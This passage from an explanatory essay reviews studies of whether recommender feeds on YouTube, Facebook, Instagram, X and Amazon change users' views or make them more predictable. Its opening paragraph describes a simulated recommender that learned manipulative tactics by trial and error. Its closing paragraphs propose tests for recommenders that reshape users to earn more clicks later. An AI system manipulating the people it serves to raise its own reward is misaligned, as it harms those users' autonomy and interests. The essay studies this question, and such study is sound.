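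Shah is probably right about the recommenders of the time, but a system can manipulate someone without inventing a plan to do so. The one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation found its three phases by trial and error and repeated what had worked. It did need a great deal of experience with users who all responded in the same way. If Shah is right, sophisticated, personal manipulation is therefore unlikely, but recommenders could still learn crude tactics that work on many people.

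### The YouTube rabbit hole

Public debate about whether feeds change people has centred on whether YouTube leads viewers to extreme videos step by step. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined about 330,000 videos from 349 channels, including mainstream media, the far-right "alt-right" and two milder groups of channels that criticized progressive politics. In 72 million comments, they found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on milder ones. It looks as if these people's preferences changed, but the comments do not show how anyone found a video, and people can become more extreme for many reasons. The researchers also collected more than two million recommendations. These led fairly easily from one of the milder groups to the other, but only YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations, led to alt-right channels.

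In a more favourable study from late 2019, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev classified around 800 political channels and found that YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream news and led viewers away from extreme material. But they, like Ribeiro's team, collected recommendations without logging in, so neither team could see what YouTube would show someone with a history of watching extreme videos. YouTube had also begun to demote borderline videos in January 2019, so neither set of recommendations is good evidence about earlier years.

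Records of what people actually watched fill part of this gap. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Few watched far-right videos, and those who did often reached them from other websites or visited sites with similar content. Viewing sessions did not tend to become more extreme. Annie Chen and colleagues compared what 1,181 people watched in 2020 with their survey answers. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel. A small group who had already expressed strong resentment about race or gender did most of that viewing, and they often subscribed to the channels or arrived through outside links.

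These studies are strong evidence that YouTube did not commonly turn ordinary viewers into extremists during the periods they cover. They provide less evidence about rare cases. If recommendations radicalized one viewer in 10,000, Chen's team would probably have had no such viewers in its sample, but YouTube's roughly two billion monthly users would have included about 200,000.

In a later experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the system's choices from the viewer's. They had automated accounts copy the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then continued to copy the person, while others only followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, those that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did, especially when the person watched a lot of partisan material. When an account switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video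 stopped reflecting its earlier leanings within about 30 videos. A system that gained from hardening people's views would be unlikely to adjust so quickly. But automated accounts have no preferences to shift, so the experiment can only test what the system recommends.

### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In the largest test of ranking, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both services. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their views on political issues, feelings about the other party and knowledge of politics did not measurably change.

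In another of these experiments, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including how extreme the users' opinions were.

The results on time spent are good evidence of influence. The lack of political effects is evidence against a large shift in preferences over three months, but not against a slow one, because participants had already used these services for years. Removing the algorithm tests whether its effects wear off quickly, which is a different question from whether they ever occurred. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election that reduced misinformation, so the control group's Facebook feed was not quite the usual one.

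The experiment that paid people to leave Facebook in 2018 found that their views on policy became less polarized, by 0.16 standard deviations. But they also knew less about the news, so they may have lost information rather than changed what they wanted. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of ranking.

### Experiments on X and a copy of YouTube

The measured effect of an algorithm can depend on whether researchers turn it on or off, as an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and they published the results in Nature in 2026. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on several questions, including policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and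 the war in Ukraine. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative.

A likely reason, the researchers found, is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and people who used it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds still reflected what the algorithm had shown them. The same could have happened on Facebook, so the 2020 results are much weaker evidence that ranking had never influenced anyone.

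This is the best field evidence so far that a feed's ranking can change political opinions. But the participants may have changed their minds because they saw different information, not because they came to want different things. They did not become more hostile to the other party or change which party they identified with. The experiment also does not show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. It may have predicted that people would engage with them, or the company may have chosen to promote them.

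For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 users without the company's help. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or opposition to democratic principles, and showed people either more or fewer of them. People who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was small, but the intervention was small too. In the longer Prosocial Ranking Challenge, hostility also fell only slightly.

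In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues gave people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations on a website that imitated YouTube. The recommendations affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their opinions about policy. This suggests that recommenders can influence what users choose without changing their preferences, at least over a short period.

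All these experiments compare one ranking with another, so they can test whether ranking influences people and, with good survey questions, whether it changes their attitudes. They cannot test for reward-seeking, because a myopic feed and a manipulative one could have the same effect on opinions.

### Are users becoming easier to predict?

There is much less evidence on predictability. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for some in about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using a measure called *Barrier-to-Exit*. If a reader rates thrillers unusually high by her own standards and later rates them unusually low, the measure adds up her ratings in between. A higher total means she had to do more to show that her taste had changed.

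Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the 20 years. This is consistent with Amazon making it harder for readers to change their habits, but Rystrøm wrote that it was no "smoking gun". The final analysis covers about 50,000 people, because the measure only exists for those who rated many books and changed their tastes. It therefore leaves out anyone the recommender had permanently locked into one genre. Ratings are also only a small part of the data Amazon's system learns from, and there are few observations from the early years. The study had no comparison group, so the rise could reflect changes in who reviews books or how they review them.

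Rystrøm cites a study of users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. The study found that the films MovieLens showed people became slightly less varied over time, but less so for users who followed its recommendations than for those who did not.

A platform could test whether its feed makes users more predictable by randomly giving some new users a personalized feed and others a chronological one for a year, then showing everyone the same random selection of posts. If a model trained on equal amounts of data about each group predicted the personalized group's clicks better, the personalized feed would have made those users more predictable. To test reward-seeking, the platform could train one recommender with $\gamma=0$ and another with $\gamma$ close to 1, and look for cases where the second gives up clicks now and gets them back later from users it has changed. No platform is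 known to have published either test.
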